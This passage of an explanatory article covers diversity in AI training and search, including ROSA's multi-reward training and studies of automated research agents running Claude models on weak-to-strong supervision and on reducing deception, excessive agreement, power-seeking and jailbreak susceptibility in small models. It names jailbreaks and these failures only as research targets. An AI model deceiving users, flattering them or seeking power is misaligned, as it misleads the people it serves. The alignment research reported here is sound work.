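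Ordinary training would average the two reward functions first. Both plans would then score 0.5, so the model would have no reason to mix them. With ROSA, the mixture is the best policy, so training doesn't need a KL penalty to preserve it.

The best amount of variety also depends on the probabilities and on the number of plans. If there were an 80% chance that forgetting was the cause, the best policy would propose reminders 80% of the time when writing two plans, but only 55% of the time when writing eight, because a larger set has more room for a less likely remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues prove these results for reward functions that each accept exactly one answer, a simpler setting than most open-ended tasks.

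They tested ROSA in several settings:

- With two directly opposed reward functions, ordinary training learned nothing because the rewards canceled out, and a DARLING-style bonus didn't help. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer.
- On mathematics problems, four reward functions accepted correct answers of different lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA covered all four ranges with no loss of accuracy.
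- When eight judges scored each answer and some of them had the wrong solution, ROSA performed better than ordinary training and than methods that penalize disagreement among judges.

The second experiment shows variety in length rather than method. But ROSA could suit rubrics well, because developers could treat each expert's rubric as a separate reward function. A bus plan that one expert rated highest would then keep its value even if most experts preferred reminders. This would work only if the rubrics gave their highest scores to different plans. If they all required reminders, ROSA would encourage other plans no more than GRPO would.

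### Nine agents with different directions

A search can also stay broad because it starts from several places. The best-known recent evidence comes from AI agents that searched for research ideas without any rubric training. The agents received an outcome score for each idea they tested, and their parameters never changed.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using labels from a weaker model that often makes mistakes. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

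Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two teams of nine agents. Each agent had its own workspace, and all of them shared findings and code. In one team, each agent got a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using tools for interpreting a model's internal workings or reweighting the training data. The other team got no directions.

To track variety, Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families, including self-training, data filtering and combining several models. The researchers calculated the entropy of the families across the agents at each step, which would be about 3.2 bits if all nine agents were working in different families. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, and its entropy fell sharply. The directed team kept working in a wider range of families.

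The directed team also scored higher, reaching 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic describes the undirected team's score as almost triple the human baseline of 0.23, which puts it a little below 0.7. The baseline came from two researchers who spent seven days tuning four existing methods.

The result fits the idea that a broader search helps, and several quite different methods scored well, from 0.62 to 0.93. But the comparison seems to rest on one team of each kind, and the starting directions may have helped because they were good rather than because they were different. The best method also transferred unevenly, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and a trial on a production model found no significant improvement.

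Wen and colleagues also found that "less imposed structure leads to better performance". When they prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, testing and then training, the agents did worse than with no workflow. Without the workflow, an agent would often run a small experiment to test an assumption before starting full training, whereas an agent following the fixed steps would carry on to the full run. A large pool of specific ideas that Claude generated in advance also did much worse than vague directions. Many of the ideas were about self-training, and others sounded principled but didn't work. These observations come from development runs, and the researchers didn't test them at full scale.

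### When starting ideas made no difference

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that starting their agents from human ideas didn't improve results. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in teams of five to make small language models less prone to problems such as deception and excessive agreement with users. A team's score combined its improvements on three to five benchmarks.

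The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. They ran 30 teams that each started from one of these ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Since all five agents in a team got the same idea, the experiment tested whether a human starting point helps, but not whether it helps to give agents in the same team different starting points.

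Chen and colleagues tested that second question in a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They gave seven teams of agents five different human ideas each, seven teams one shared idea each, and seven teams none. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured entropy over eleven consecutive methods at a time. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, about the entropy of a 92-to-8 split between two families. No group did clearly better, although the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

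Several differences between the studies could explain the results:

- In the first study, the directions were vague. In the second, each was a complete method, and the agents had to implement it faithfully before changing it. The poor results from Claude's pool of specific ideas suggest that this matters.
- The directed team in the first study stayed varied, while the August teams soon converged. The August result therefore shows that different starting ideas may not keep a search broad, and says less about what would happen if it stayed broad.
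- The August teams all began with a shared survey of existing research, so even those without human ideas had plenty of places to start.
- Some problems may have one family of methods that works best. On the problem of excessive agreement, 98% of the August agents' methods used the same basic kind of training.

The August experiment has more repetitions, but it covers only one problem. Across all ten problems, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they scored. On average, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when their methods were slightly more varied. The variety may not have caused this progress, because early improvements are usually easier to find.

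On two problems, the researchers also required novelty throughout the search. A judge with web access rejected any proposal it rated as not surprising enough. This reverses MoDA's order, since an idea must be novel before the agents can test its quality. The winning methods became more novel, and their benchmark scores matched or beat those from ordinary runs. In simulated conversations, however, the new method was much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing excessive agreement. The filter compared each proposal with published research, not with the team's other proposals, so all five agents could still have settled on the same new idea.
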